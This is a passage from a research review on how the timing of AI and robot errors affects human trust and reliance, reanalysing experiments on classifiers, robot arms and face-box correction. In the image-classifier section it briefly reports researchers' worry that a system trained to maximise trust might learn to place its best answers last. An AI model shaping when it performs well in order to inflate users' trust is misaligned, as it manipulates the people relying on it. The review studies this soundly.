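How often people submitted the house the system suggested is a poor measure of trust, because they could check it first. On the first task, before they had any experience with the system, people who asked for help submitted a right suggestion about 40% of the time and a wrong one about 8% of the time. How often people asked for help is a better measure, because they decided to ask before seeing the suggestion. It changed much less than the ratings did. Even after a wrong session, most people in most groups kept asking,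 probably because asking took one click and might save them from looking through 12 houses. Only the group that never got right advice largely stopped asking. The share of that group who asked fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last.

The experiment could not capture how a bad start makes people stop using a tool, because it paid participants an extra £1 for each session they returned to. Someone who closes a free tool after two bad answers has no such reason to return, and never sees the improvement that restored the house-hunters' trust.

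### One assistant for three kinds of task

A first impression could also carry over from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues, working mainly at Delft University of Technology, designed the 240-person experiment with a simulated assistant to test this, and presented it at a conference in April 2026. Each person worked through ten cases of each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. The researchers used all six possible task orders equally often.

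In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. Before each task and after each case, they estimated how likely the AI was to get the next case right.

1. People did not start afresh with each task. Someone whose belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher (4 points in a simpler analysis).
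2. Within a task, people learned about half as fast as the counting model prescribes.
3. People handed over more cases when they thought the AI more accurate. Ten extra points of belief went with about 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer.

The third result comes with a claim that beliefs about the AI drive these choices more than people's confidence in themselves, but the difference is modest. In a model that included both, each ten-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of handing over a case by about 21%, and the same increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

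### How much really carries over

The first result may partly reflect differences between people. Some people expect a lot from any machine, and they give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if they learn nothing from either. In the experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task expecting accuracy to be about 8 points higher.

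When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over almost vanished, from 3 points in 10 to 0.4 (p = 0.41). They put this result in an appendix, and the paper's summary of the finding does not mention it. The result is not decisive, because each person contributed only two starting beliefs, one for the second task and one for the third. Someone who happens to begin the second task unusually hopeful will probably also end it hopeful, because people learn slowly. If they then begin the third task at their usual level, their starting belief falls after a hopeful ending, which hides some of the real carry-over.

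The random order of the tasks gives a better test because it determined how accurate the AI had been in the previous task. Each extra point of accuracy in that task raised people's starting belief in the next one by 0.088 points. The AI was 60 points more accurate on picture questions than on grammar, so having just done picture questions rather than grammar raised the starting belief by about 5 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 8).

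That is close to what the headline figure implies. A counting user whose starting opinion has the weight of ten cases moves halfway to the AI's actual record after ten real ones. Participants moved about half that much, so people coming from the two tasks would finish them about 15 points apart. Three-tenths of that is 4.5 points. The carry-over therefore seems real but small, because people who learn slowly during a task have little new opinion to take to the next one.

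Whether this counts as an order effect depends on whether people were starting their second or third task. Those starting their second had seen different evidence, since some had watched the AI fail at grammar and others had watched it succeed with pictures. Those starting their third had seen the same two tasks in opposite orders, so someone who weighed all the cases equally would start it with the same belief in either order. A difference there would mean that the latest task weighed more, which is a recency effect. The published analyses combine the second and third tasks. They also leave out the most direct comparison, which is how often people relied on the AI at the end depending on which task came first.

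Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since people were using one assistant, and a system that misses seven out of ten grammar questions may well be poor in general. Someone who knows nothing else about its travel planning can reasonably lower their expectations a little.

A sensible user would carry over more trust or distrust between similar tasks than between different ones, and there is older evidence that people do. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), about 30 people in each of two settings, household work and driving, saw a robot succeed or fail at one task and rated their trust in it for others. Their trust changed more for similar tasks, but it also changed somewhat for different ones. This resembles the betting game, where people who were misled on one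 type of question cut their bets on both trivia and maths, but more on the type that had misled them.

### Starting with a strong or a weak task

Suppose two people want help planning trips from an AI assistant that gets this task right 60% of the time. One has just used it for picture questions and the other for grammar. The first starts out about 5 points more confident in the assistant. If the second would let it plan 30% of the trips, the first would let it plan about 32%. After ten trips, if both learn as slowly as the participants did, the gap in confidence is still about 4 points.

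Two extra trips in a hundred is a small effect, much smaller than the effect of being a trusting person. But an average can hide larger effects on some people. Someone who expects to get 60% of trips right alone might expect the AI to get 58% right after the grammar task and 63% after the picture questions. If they choose whichever seems better, they would do every trip themselves in the first case and none in the second.

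An impression carried over from one task to another should matter most when users cannot check the second task. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every case, even when they had chosen to answer themselves, so this feedback kept correcting the impressions they arrived with. In ordinary use, people who plan their own trips learn nothing more about the AI's plans, and people who accept its plans may not find out that they are bad. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports two experiments on this carry-over. In one, a systematic AI error in one prediction task made people trust and use the AI less in a second one. In the other, people judged an AI on unfamiliar material by how it had done on familiar material. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback struggle to tell a good assistant from a bad one, so an impression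 formed on a task they can check may be all they have to go on.

### Weeks, months and years

The house search study ran for four days and included six tasks. In the multipurpose assistant study, people switched between tasks in a single experiment of 30 cases, so it shows how far an impression spreads across tasks but not how long it lasts. Participants in both studies had no reason to use the system outside the experiment, and they were not told of any update that would have led them to judge it afresh.

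Longer studies exist, but they do not vary users' first experiences with the AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance and trust immediately after people have used a system. It points to work on whether chess players improved as they used AI feedback over time, and to the interviews with logistics professionals in Kahr's dissertation. Kahr and colleagues published those interviews, which the freight company DB Schenker supported, as *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025). The professionals came to trust the planning system over the years, although they knew its flaws.

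The experts' accounts fit the idea that early disappointments fade with long experience, but cannot establish it. The experts were relying on memory, nobody compared them with colleagues who had a smoother start, and anyone who stopped using the system because of a bad first month would be hard to find years later.

Companies that run AI assistants could answer this question from their own records. Whether an assistant gets someone's first few requests right is partly luck, so a company could take people who began with the same kinds of request and compare how much they were using the assistant three months later, depending on whether those first answers were right. The comparison would include people who stopped using the assistant, whereas the laboratory studies paid participants to stay.

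## Image classifiers and robots that fail at the start or at the end

Kim, Yang and Zhang found that people relied less on an algorithm after an early error than after a late one, as did Kahr and colleagues. In one experiment with an image classifier and several with robots, however, people trusted the system least when it failed at the end. The two sets of experiments also differ in when researchers measured people's responses. In most of those where late failures were worse, people gave a rating only once, after the last case, when a late failure was still fresh in their minds.

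### One false alarm in 14 images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people online to check 14 images that an AI had apparently labelled. Some played military operators looking for security risks on a battlefield, and others played social-media moderators protecting teenagers. Participants saw each image's label, said whether they agreed with it and then learned the correct answer. The classifier made at most one error, always a false alarm that flagged something harmless as dangerous. There were 16 groups of about 23 people. Depending on the group, the error was mild or severe, and it came on the first image, on the last, at a random place in between or not at all.

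To decide which errors were severe, the researchers had 117 other people rate 30 candidate images beforehand. Participants may not have had to judge severity themselves, because the feedback in the survey's printed example called the error "a very minor misclassification". After the last image, they filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire with a 1-to-5 scale.

| Average trust | Error on first image | Error at a random place | Error on last image | No error |
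|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.01 | 3.33 |

Timing (F = 6.90, p < 0.001) and severity (F = 4.28, p = 0.039) both had significant effects on trust, and the effect of timing depended on severity (F = 4.34, p = 0.005). Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image. Setting had no significant effect overall (p = 0.12).

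The difference between an error at the start (3.11) and one at the end (3.01) is only 0.10 points. The two no-error groups differ by 0.14, though neither saw the classifier fail, so the smaller gap could easily be chance. Much of the timing effect comes from comparing people who saw an error with people who saw none, which has nothing to do with order. When the researchers left out the no-error groups, the p-value for timing rose to 0.047, and the interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

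The better evidence for a recency effect comes from the severe errors alone. Trust was 0.26 points lower when the severe error came last than when it came first. If the groups were equal in size, that difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant before correcting for multiple comparisons. For mild errors, the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction.

### Problems with the statistics

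The published F values do not fit the group averages. Average trust was 3.03 after severe errors and 3.27 after mild ones. With about 180 people in each group, that difference should produce an F of about 14, but the published value is 4.28. The reported effect size (a partial eta squared of 0.04) also implies an F of about 14. One likely cause is a common software default that makes each test apply to a single reference group instead of all participants. The timing test would then apply only to severe errors in one setting, apparently the military one.

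Recalculating from the averages gives an F of about 4.4 for timing across all participants, which is still significant. Without the no-error groups, F falls below 1.5, which is not close to significant. The interaction between timing and severity still holds after recalculation, with values close to those in the paper. So the data don't support a general claim that late errors are worse, but they give some support to the narrower claim that severe late errors are.

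The researchers also compared the 16 groups in pairs. The only significant differences were in the military setting, where people who saw a severe error on the last image trusted the classifier 0.74 to 0.91 points less than people who saw a mild error or none. None of these differences was between a severe last error and a severe first one, so the comparisons show that a severe error at the end lowers trust, but not that it lowers trust more than the same error at the start.

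They also don't show that military operators are less forgiving than moderators. Compared with no error, a severe last error lowered trust by 0.55 points in the social-media setting and 0.85 points in the military setting. The smaller drop was not significant (p = 0.34), but the researchers seem to have corrected for all 120 possible pairs of groups. The drop is about three standard errors, which would be significant if tested alone. The two drops differ by 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.25, and the test of whether the pattern changed with the setting was not significant (p = 0.58).

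### Severity

In their plan for the experiment, *Examining Trust Erosion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Freel, Pias and colleagues predicted that severe errors would lower trust wherever they occurred, and that mild errors would do more harm late than early. The first prediction held up fairly well. Trust averaged 3.33 in the groups that saw no errors, and was 0.35 points lower when a severe error came on the first image and 0.61 lower when it came on the last. The second prediction failed, because people who had seen a mild error trusted the classifier about as much as people who had seen none. A study whose errors are too mild to lower trust will find no order effect, even if people weigh early and late cases differently.

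The severity of errors should matter to anyone deciding whether to use a system, because severe errors have worse consequences for them. Someone who only counted right and wrong labels would react equally to mild and severe errors. But severity gives no reason to judge a severe error more harshly because it came last.

Trust may also be harder to repair after a severe failure. The 2024 plan describes a 97-person experiment by Filipa Correia and colleagues with a social robot that malfunctioned during a joint task. When the robot justified its failure, people lost less trust, but only if the consequences were mild.

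### One rating, just after the last image

Participants who saw the error first then saw 13 correct labels, and some changed their minds. One moderator wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Participants who saw the error last answered the questionnaire immediately afterward. Their lower ratings could reflect a lasting loss of trust or a fresh memory of the error that another ten correct labels would have outweighed. The study cannot distinguish the two because it collected only one rating from each participant.

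The study also did not measure reliance. The researchers asked people whether they agreed with each label but did not report the answers. Those answers could not have shown how an error on the last image affected later behaviour, because no images followed it.

Freel and colleagues worry that developers could exploit the recency effect by putting a system's best answers last, and that a system trained to maximise trust might learn to do this by itself. They did not test either possibility. In their data, moving a severe error from the last image to the first raised trust by about a quarter of a point, and they probably measured this gain when it was largest.

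A 2025 student project in Berlin measured dependence as well as trust. Mesters analysed data from 197 people who estimated the percentage of orange pixels in images with help from a simulated assistant, which gave faulty advice on 10% of trials. Contrary to Mesters's prediction, participants rated their trust higher after an early error than after a late one, but how much weight they gave the assistant's advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

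### Robots that fail early, in the middle or late

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) varied when a robot's reliability dropped during a run. Participants could change how much the robot did on its own. The drops affected their trust and how often and when they made those changes. According to a later summary by another group, people were slightly more likely to take control when the drop came in the middle or late in the run, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

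Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, then recorded trust during the run instead of by questionnaire afterwards. They found that early drops in reliability did lower trust, but that the usual rating after the run did not show the loss. They also found that trust has inertia: it depends on its earlier level and takes time to change. The later summary describes trust as falling steeply when the robot became unreliable and climbing slowly once it worked well again. If so, people who saw an early failure had time to regain trust before the final questionnaire, unlike those who saw a late one.

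Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it.

The clearest evidence that failure at the end hurts most is a 2024 study, *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm collecting parts for a flat-pack table. The robot succeeded in two, delivered only some of the parts in two and failed completely in two. Three groups saw the same videos, with the failures first, in the middle or last. After a short memory game, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7.

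| Position of the failures | Competence | Trust | Average of the ratings after each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.93 | 3.68 | 3.46 |
| Middle | 2.88 | 3.65 | 3.73 |
| Last | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.61 |

People who saw the failures last gave significantly lower final ratings for both competence and trust. The gap from the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap between severe first and last errors in the classifier study. Failures at the start lowered ratings no more than failures in the middle, so there was no sign of primacy. The groups had only about 18 people each, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The late failures may also have made people suspect that the robot had broken down, but that would hardly justify lower ratings of its past competence, which some of the questions covered.

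After each video, people rated how well the robot had done in that video, and these ratings did not differ between the groups. Luebbers and colleagues conclude that asking for ratings at regular intervals counteracts recency bias. But anyone who graded the six videos accurately would produce the same average in any order, even if the last video dominated their opinion of the robot. The ratings do suggest that all three groups recognised the failures equally well, and that the difference arose when people combined the six videos into one opinion.

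The repeated ratings in the insect experiment were different, because they asked about trust in the whole system.

In *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust* (2017), Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues used an interactive storyboard in which a home robot carried out ten tasks, either correctly or with small or big errors. In the versions with errors, the robot still did four of the tasks correctly. An emergency scenario at the end tested whether people still trusted it. Bigger errors went with a greater loss of trust. *A matter of consequences* (2024), the researchers' later account of their work, covers 154 participants in the storyboard study and adds that errors did the most damage when they were severe and came at the beginning.

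The later account also covers a study with a physical robot in a real house, which the researchers had described in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*. Over three weeks, the robot made severe errors on either the first or the last day, and the study ended with another emergency scenario. The researchers report that the timing of the errors was related to the loss of trust. If errors on the first day still affected trust three weeks later, that would be strong evidence of a lasting first impression, but only six people took part, so one unusual participant could have changed the result.

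### How the moment of measurement could split the results

The same person can appear to show primacy, recency or no order effect, depending on when the researcher asks. The table follows two of the users from the 20-case example through 14 cases with one error, on either the first or the last case. Both users start at 50%.

| When the researcher asks | Counting, error first | Counting, error last | Constant learning rate of 0.2, error first | Constant learning rate of 0.2, error last |
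|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every case, then averages the answers | 73% | 86% | 80% | 85% |
| Once, after case 14 | 88% | 88% | 97% | 78% |
| Once, after ten more correct cases | 92% | 92% | over 99% | 98% |

The user with the constant learning rate learns the same way in all three rows. The early error looks worse by 5 points in the average, but the late error looks worse by 19 points in a single rating after case 14. Ten correct cases later, the remaining gap of about 2 points would be too small for most experiments to detect.

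Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Kim, Yang and Zhang, like Kahr and colleagues, followed people's decisions over a run of cases and found early errors worse. Freel and colleagues and Luebbers and colleagues asked for an overall opinion at the end and found late failures worse, at least when they were severe. Desai and colleagues' 2013 experiment is especially useful because it used both kinds of measurement, and the early loss of trust appeared in only one. Luebbers and colleagues advise researchers to continue a session past any failure, which would move a study from the second row of the table towards the third.

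The timing of the trust measurement cannot explain everything, though. Rossi and colleagues tested trust after the last task, when a late severe error should have been freshest, and still found that early severe errors reduced trust more. Their test was an emergency, which may have led people to consider whether the robot was dependable at all instead of how well it had just performed. The entomologists in the insect experiment also estimated accuracy at the end, and those who had seen the wrong labels first gave lower estimates.

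Luebbers and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which people watched an ultimate Frisbee player demonstrate skills from weakest to strongest or the reverse. People gave more weight to the early skills when they assessed the player once at the end, but not when they did so after each skill. People who assessed the robot arm once at the end had instead given more weight to the latest videos. A single assessment at the end therefore does not always produce a recency effect, and whatever made the Frisbee judges favour the early skills may also have affected the entomologists.

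## Correcting face boxes drawn by an image model

Many of the experiments so far had only 20 or 30 people in each group, so their estimates of order effects are rough. Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with about 120 people in each group. They were interested in explanatory interactive learning, in which people improve a model by looking at its decisions and the reasons for them, and correcting the reasons that are wrong. If early failures or successes distorted these corrections, developers would be training the model on bad feedback. The kitchen-video experiment suggested that this could happen, but Pesenti and colleagues doubted that its results applied to explanatory interactive learning, partly because the students in that experiment could not correct the tool.

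### The task

Participants looked at blurred photographs, each with one face and a box they believed an image model had drawn around it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or click on a better position. The researchers had actually placed every box themselves. A correct box matched the face exactly, a partly wrong one overlapped the right position by 25%, and a wrong one missed the face altogether. The researchers classed half the images as easy and half as hard, based on how well people in pilot studies had placed the boxes.

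The main measure of reliance was agreement, the share of the model's box that the participant's final box still covered. A participant who confirmed the model's box had an agreement of 1. A "perfect corrector", who ignored the model and put every box exactly on the face, would score 1 on correct boxes, 0.25 on partly wrong ones and 0 on wrong ones. So agreement can be well above zero even for someone who doesn't rely on the model.

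### Errors early or late in one session

In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images. The boxes were correct on 24 images, partly wrong on eight and wrong on eight. One group saw 12 of the 16 images with faulty boxes in the first half of the session, another saw 12 in the second half, and a third saw eight in each half.

| Measure | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
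|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with faulty boxes, hard images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with faulty boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Overlap of the participant's box with the true position | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Rating of the model, from 1 to 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The only clear difference is on hard images with faulty boxes, where people who had met the errors early agreed with the model less, by 0.05. Each person saw eight of these boxes, and confirming one instead of correcting it raises their agreement on them by about 0.1, so the gap amounts to about half a box per person over the whole session. The early-error group's corrections were no more accurate overall. However, the gap is about half a standard deviation of the variation between people, similar to the gaps in the kitchen-video experiment. It is also nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an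 unlikely explanation.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this may be a small primacy effect, in which early failures made people rely less on the model when they were unsure. But a user who weighs every case equally could produce the same gap. The early-error group saw most of the faulty boxes while the model's record was poor, and the late-error group saw most of them after a good first half. Suppose a user starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure, recognises every faulty box, and counts every case equally. If the errors are evenly spread within each half, this user's estimate of the model's accuracy when faulty boxes appear averages 45% in the early-error order and 68% in the late-error order. Someone who relies on the model more when its record is better will then accept more faulty boxes in the late-error order, without giving early cases extra weight. The insect experiment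 has a similar averaging problem.

The ratings are a fairer test of primacy because everyone gave them after the same 40 boxes. The two reversed groups differed by 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. Since ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, a small effect is still possible, but not one close to the 1.4 standard deviations that separated the entomologists' estimates of accuracy.

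There are other reasons to be careful with the gap in agreement. The late-error group saw most of the faulty boxes after 20 images, when they may have been tired. The researchers also shuffled the images only once for each group, so any quirk of that order, such as a hard face straight after a similar one, would have affected everyone in the group. If people in the early-error group relied less on the model, they should also have moved more of the correct boxes on hard images, but the researchers report no such difference.

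### The same second session for everyone

The second experiment, with 354 participants, avoids most of these problems because only the first session differed between the groups. In the second session, everyone saw each faulty box at the same point and after the same amount of practice, so any difference between the groups there could come only from the first session.

The researchers also made the second session more sensitive. They reused the images from the first experiment but changed four wrong boxes into partly wrong ones, because the gap in that experiment had been clearest on partly wrong boxes.

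| Measure | First session 40% right | First session 60% right | First session 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, first session | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Perfect corrector, first session | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Agreement, second session | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Perfect corrector, second session | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rating of the model, from 1 to 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Agreement in the second session was almost the same in all three groups, and slightly higher after the worst start. These averages could not show much, though, because a gap of 0.05 on the eight hard images with faulty boxes would change the average over 40 images by only 0.01. The better evidence comes from the analysis that detected the gap in the first experiment. It found no significant effect of order on agreement in the second experiment, which had about as many people.

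The analysis did find an effect on the accuracy of people's corrections, but it was tiny. On faulty boxes, the group with the worst start scored 0.68, against 0.69 and 0.70 in the other groups (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001 for the two comparisons). The statistical model used about 13,000 judgements, so even differences of 0.01 can be statistically significant. It also assumed that faulty boxes affect everyone's accuracy equally, which tends to make such p-values too small. The researchers say the result may be noise.

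The lack of a gap is surprising. A user who judged the model by counting its successes and failures across both sessions would start the second with an estimate of about 40% after the poor start and 79% after the good one, and the two estimates would still differ by 27 points on average over the second session. So either people disregarded the first session, or their opinion of the model had little influence on where they put the boxes.

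The first-session results leave open whether the groups formed different impressions of the model. Pesenti and colleagues use the rise in agreement from 0.42 to 0.70 to check that people had noticed how accurate the model was. But a perfect corrector's agreement also rises, from 0.51 to 0.84, and people in each group fell short of it by roughly the same proportion. The rise shows that people could see which boxes were wrong, and it would have occurred even if the groups had held the same opinion of the model. Participants' ratings of the model after the first session could settle the question, but the paper gives only one set of averages, apparently from after the second. If the ratings already matched after the first session, there was no difference in first impressions to carry over.

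### The update as a fresh start

The researchers told participants at the start that there would be a break to update the model with users' feedback. Between the sessions, participants waited five seconds for this supposed update. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may have reset their expectations at that point, and describe this as reassuring "provided users are informed about model updates". But everyone was told about the update, so the experiment cannot show whether the announcement caused the reset, or whether first impressions fade when nobody announces a change.

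Other research gives some support to the idea that an announcement helps. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied model updates, apologies, denials and promises as ways to regain people's trust after an AI's errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites their work as evidence that even a bare notice of an update can help to repair trust. It also cites research in which users often kept their trust after an update made the system worse, so a notice may sometimes lead people to trust a system more than they should.

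Many real updates are unannounced, and people are poor at noticing them. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match historical portraits over eight trials, using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random each time. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20. After each trial from the second onwards, participants judged whether the model had changed since the last one, and they were right 49% of the time. They said it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of the cases where it had not, so they could not reliably tell when it had changed. Users who don't know that a system has changed have no reason to reassess it, so a bad first impression may last longer than it did in the face-box experiment.

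People who discard everything they have learned about an AI after each update also have to learn its strengths again. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users find out over many interactions which cases an AI gets right, and argues that updates should stay compatible with those expectations.

To test whether the announcement caused the reset, researchers could repeat the second experiment and tell half of each group only that they were taking a break. If it did, a gap should appear among the people who heard nothing about an update. If no gap appears there either, people's opinion of the model probably has little influence on this task.

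### Correcting a model and trusting it

Pesenti and colleagues based their task on an experiment in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In that experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 unblurred photographs in three rounds. A simulated system drew boxes around faces and made 18 errors in all. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes, and the others only said whether the system was right.

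People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less (F = 7.61, p < 0.01) and thought it less accurate. The timing of the errors had no detectable effect on trust, as expected if trust depends on the total number of errors, because every group saw 18 errors in 90 images. Participants did notice the change in accuracy, since those who saw it rise rated the system as having improved far more than those who saw it fall. With about 51 people for each pattern of errors, though, the experiment could have missed a difference in trust of a third of a standard deviation. It also measured trust only by questionnaire and did not measure reliance.

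The evidence that correcting boxes has an effect is weaker than it first appeared. In the 2020 study, the people who corrected boxes had also heard that the system would update between rounds, and the others had not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) added a group that only corrected boxes and a group that only heard about updates, and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Among 107 people, hearing about updates made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy. Correcting had no significant effect on trust either, although the abstract says that it lowered trust. The people who corrected boxes did think that the system had got worse over the session, though the difference only just reached significance. The study reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an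 independent replication.

The new experiment provides little evidence on whether an announcement can erase a bad start, since the system's accuracy never changed and no participant experienced a bad start. It does show why a group with constant accuracy is useful. Participants' estimates of accuracy fell from the first round to the third, although the system was equally accurate in both. In two further experiments, 144 and 94 people reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Their estimates rose over the rounds, again with constant accuracy, and the rise remained when Honeycutt and colleagues balanced the order of the passages. So people's opinion of a system can drift in either direction for reasons unrelated to its performance, and researchers who use only one order could mistake the drift for a response to the system's errors.

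### Why the model's record may have mattered so little

Participants in the face-box experiments could often see where the face was, so they would correct a faulty box whatever they thought of the model. On easy images with faulty boxes in the first experiment, agreement was between 0.13 and 0.15, close to the 0.125 that a perfect corrector would have scored. The researchers blurred the photographs to leave more room for an order effect, but only the hard images seem to have left enough.

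The six-second limit could have increased or reduced the influence of people's opinion of the model. Some people might have accepted a doubtful box without checking it, which would increase that influence. Others might have concentrated on finding the face and had no time to think about the model's record. The limit also removed some of the most relevant cases. The researchers excluded 6% to 8% of the responses because people had not answered or were still moving the box at the last moment, and these were probably the images on which they were least sure. Including the last-moment answers did not change the results, but nobody knows what the people who failed to answer would have done.

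Correcting a model also differs from taking its advice. Participants were told to evaluate the model and to move any box that could be "better positioned (even slightly)". Moving a box took one click, as did confirming it, so relying on the model saved no effort. In the legal-case experiment, by contrast, people had to decide how far to move towards an answer they could not check by looking. Participants in the face-box experiments never placed a box before seeing the model's, so their agreement with it may overstate their reliance.

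The boxes came without confidence scores, and participants never learned the true position. In *Adjust for Trust*, people saw the AI's answer with a confidence score between 50% and 100%, made a final decision, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. In the betting game, a few wrong answers with high scores lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. In the face-box task, an early failure could discredit only the boxes, since there were no scores, and people might not have noticed it on a hard image. An experiment that used only hard images, put a score beside each box and showed the true position after each answer would make early failures more likely to cause a lasting drop in reliance.

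## Why early cases might outweigh later ones

Early failures strongly affected the entomologists who judged insect labels but had almost no effect on the people who corrected face boxes. An explanation of primacy should fit both results and ideally also show when late failures do more harm. Several of the five main candidates come from psychology and economics and are older than most of the experiments with AI, so they weren't devised to fit those results.

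### Adjusting a belief one case at a time

Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model describes a person who holds a current belief and moves it up or down with each new piece of evidence. Applied to an AI, the belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how reliable the person thinks it is:

after a failure: new belief = old belief − α × strength of the failure × old belief

after a success: new belief = old belief + β × strength of the success × (1 − old belief)

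The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good news, respectively. Suppose both are 0.2 and all evidence has full strength. A failure then lowers a belief of 90% by 18 points and a belief of 40% by 8, while a success raises the same beliefs by 2 and 12 points. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe it in terms of anchors, with the same bad news moving a larger anchor more.

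With these values, the model has the constant learning rate from the 20-case example, so it produces recency when good and bad evidence are mixed and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. For example, a full-strength failure leaves 80% of the old belief and a half-strength failure leaves 90%, so together they leave 72% in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out this prediction for auditors, who also collect evidence piece by piece. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with mixed evidence, as the model predicts. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value, and it persisted after training.

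In the model, early items can outweigh later ones in two situations. If people judge a short, simple series only once, at the end, they start from the first item and adjust once for all the rest, so the first item gets disproportionate weight. In a long series, people tire and react less to each new item, which favours early items however often they give a judgement. Hogarth and Einhorn counted up to 12 items as short and 17 or more as long. They added that people work through complex items one at a time even when asked for a judgement only at the end, in which case later items again outweigh earlier ones.

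On the simplest reading, later cases should have counted more in the insect experiment (recency), because participants rated their trust throughout and saw mixed evidence. Instead, early cases counted more in the entomologists' final estimates (primacy). They may have become less sensitive to new evidence over the long series of 40 photographs. The table shows where a person who starts at 50% would end if they recognised every wrong label.

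| How far each photograph moves the belief towards 0% or 100% | Right-first | Wrong-first |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20% of the way | 1% | 99% |
| 20% of the way at first, shrinking by a twentieth with each photograph | 35% | 59% |
| 20% of the way at first, shrinking by a tenth with each photograph | 72% | 24% |

Early cases outweigh later ones only if this fraction shrinks faster than it does for a counting user, whose fractions run 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. A modest change in how fast it shrinks turns an extreme recency effect into a large primacy effect. Nourani and colleagues did not measure how quickly the entomologists' attention faded, so the model can fit their result but did not predict it.

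The model also fits the false-alarm experiment poorly. People rated the classifier once, after 14 images, which is close to a short series with a single final judgement. An early error should therefore have hurt more, yet severe errors seemed to do more harm when they came last. The model could still hold here too, because participants judged each image and learned the answer before going on to the next, which may have led them to update their opinion case by case. The same explanation would cover the robot-arm videos. Only the ultimate Frisbee experiment by Smith and colleagues, where early skills weighed more in a single final judgement, fits the model without it.

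The contrast effect is harder to reconcile with the experiments on a single large error. Under that effect, a failure after a long good run should reduce reliance the most, because the user's belief in the AI has further to fall. But Kim, Yang and Zhang, like Kahr and colleagues, found that late errors reduced reliance less than early ones.

Primacy and recency can also occur together. *First Impression Bias* (2020) reports that financial analysts gave more weight to their earliest and latest experiences than to those in between. This pattern would arise if a person's sensitivity to new cases dropped sharply after the first few and then levelled off. An experiment that only reverses the sequence could miss this pattern.

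### Reading later cases in the light of earlier ones

Hogarth and Einhorn's model assumes that people see each case correctly and differ only in how much they react to it. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) instead assumes that people misread some evidence but update their beliefs perfectly from what they think they saw. A person wants to know which of two hypotheses is true, and begins by thinking them equally likely. When a piece of evidence contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, they misread it as support with probability q. They always read supporting evidence correctly. If q is 0, they update as an ideal statistician would, and if q is 1, the first piece of evidence permanently decides which hypothesis they favour.

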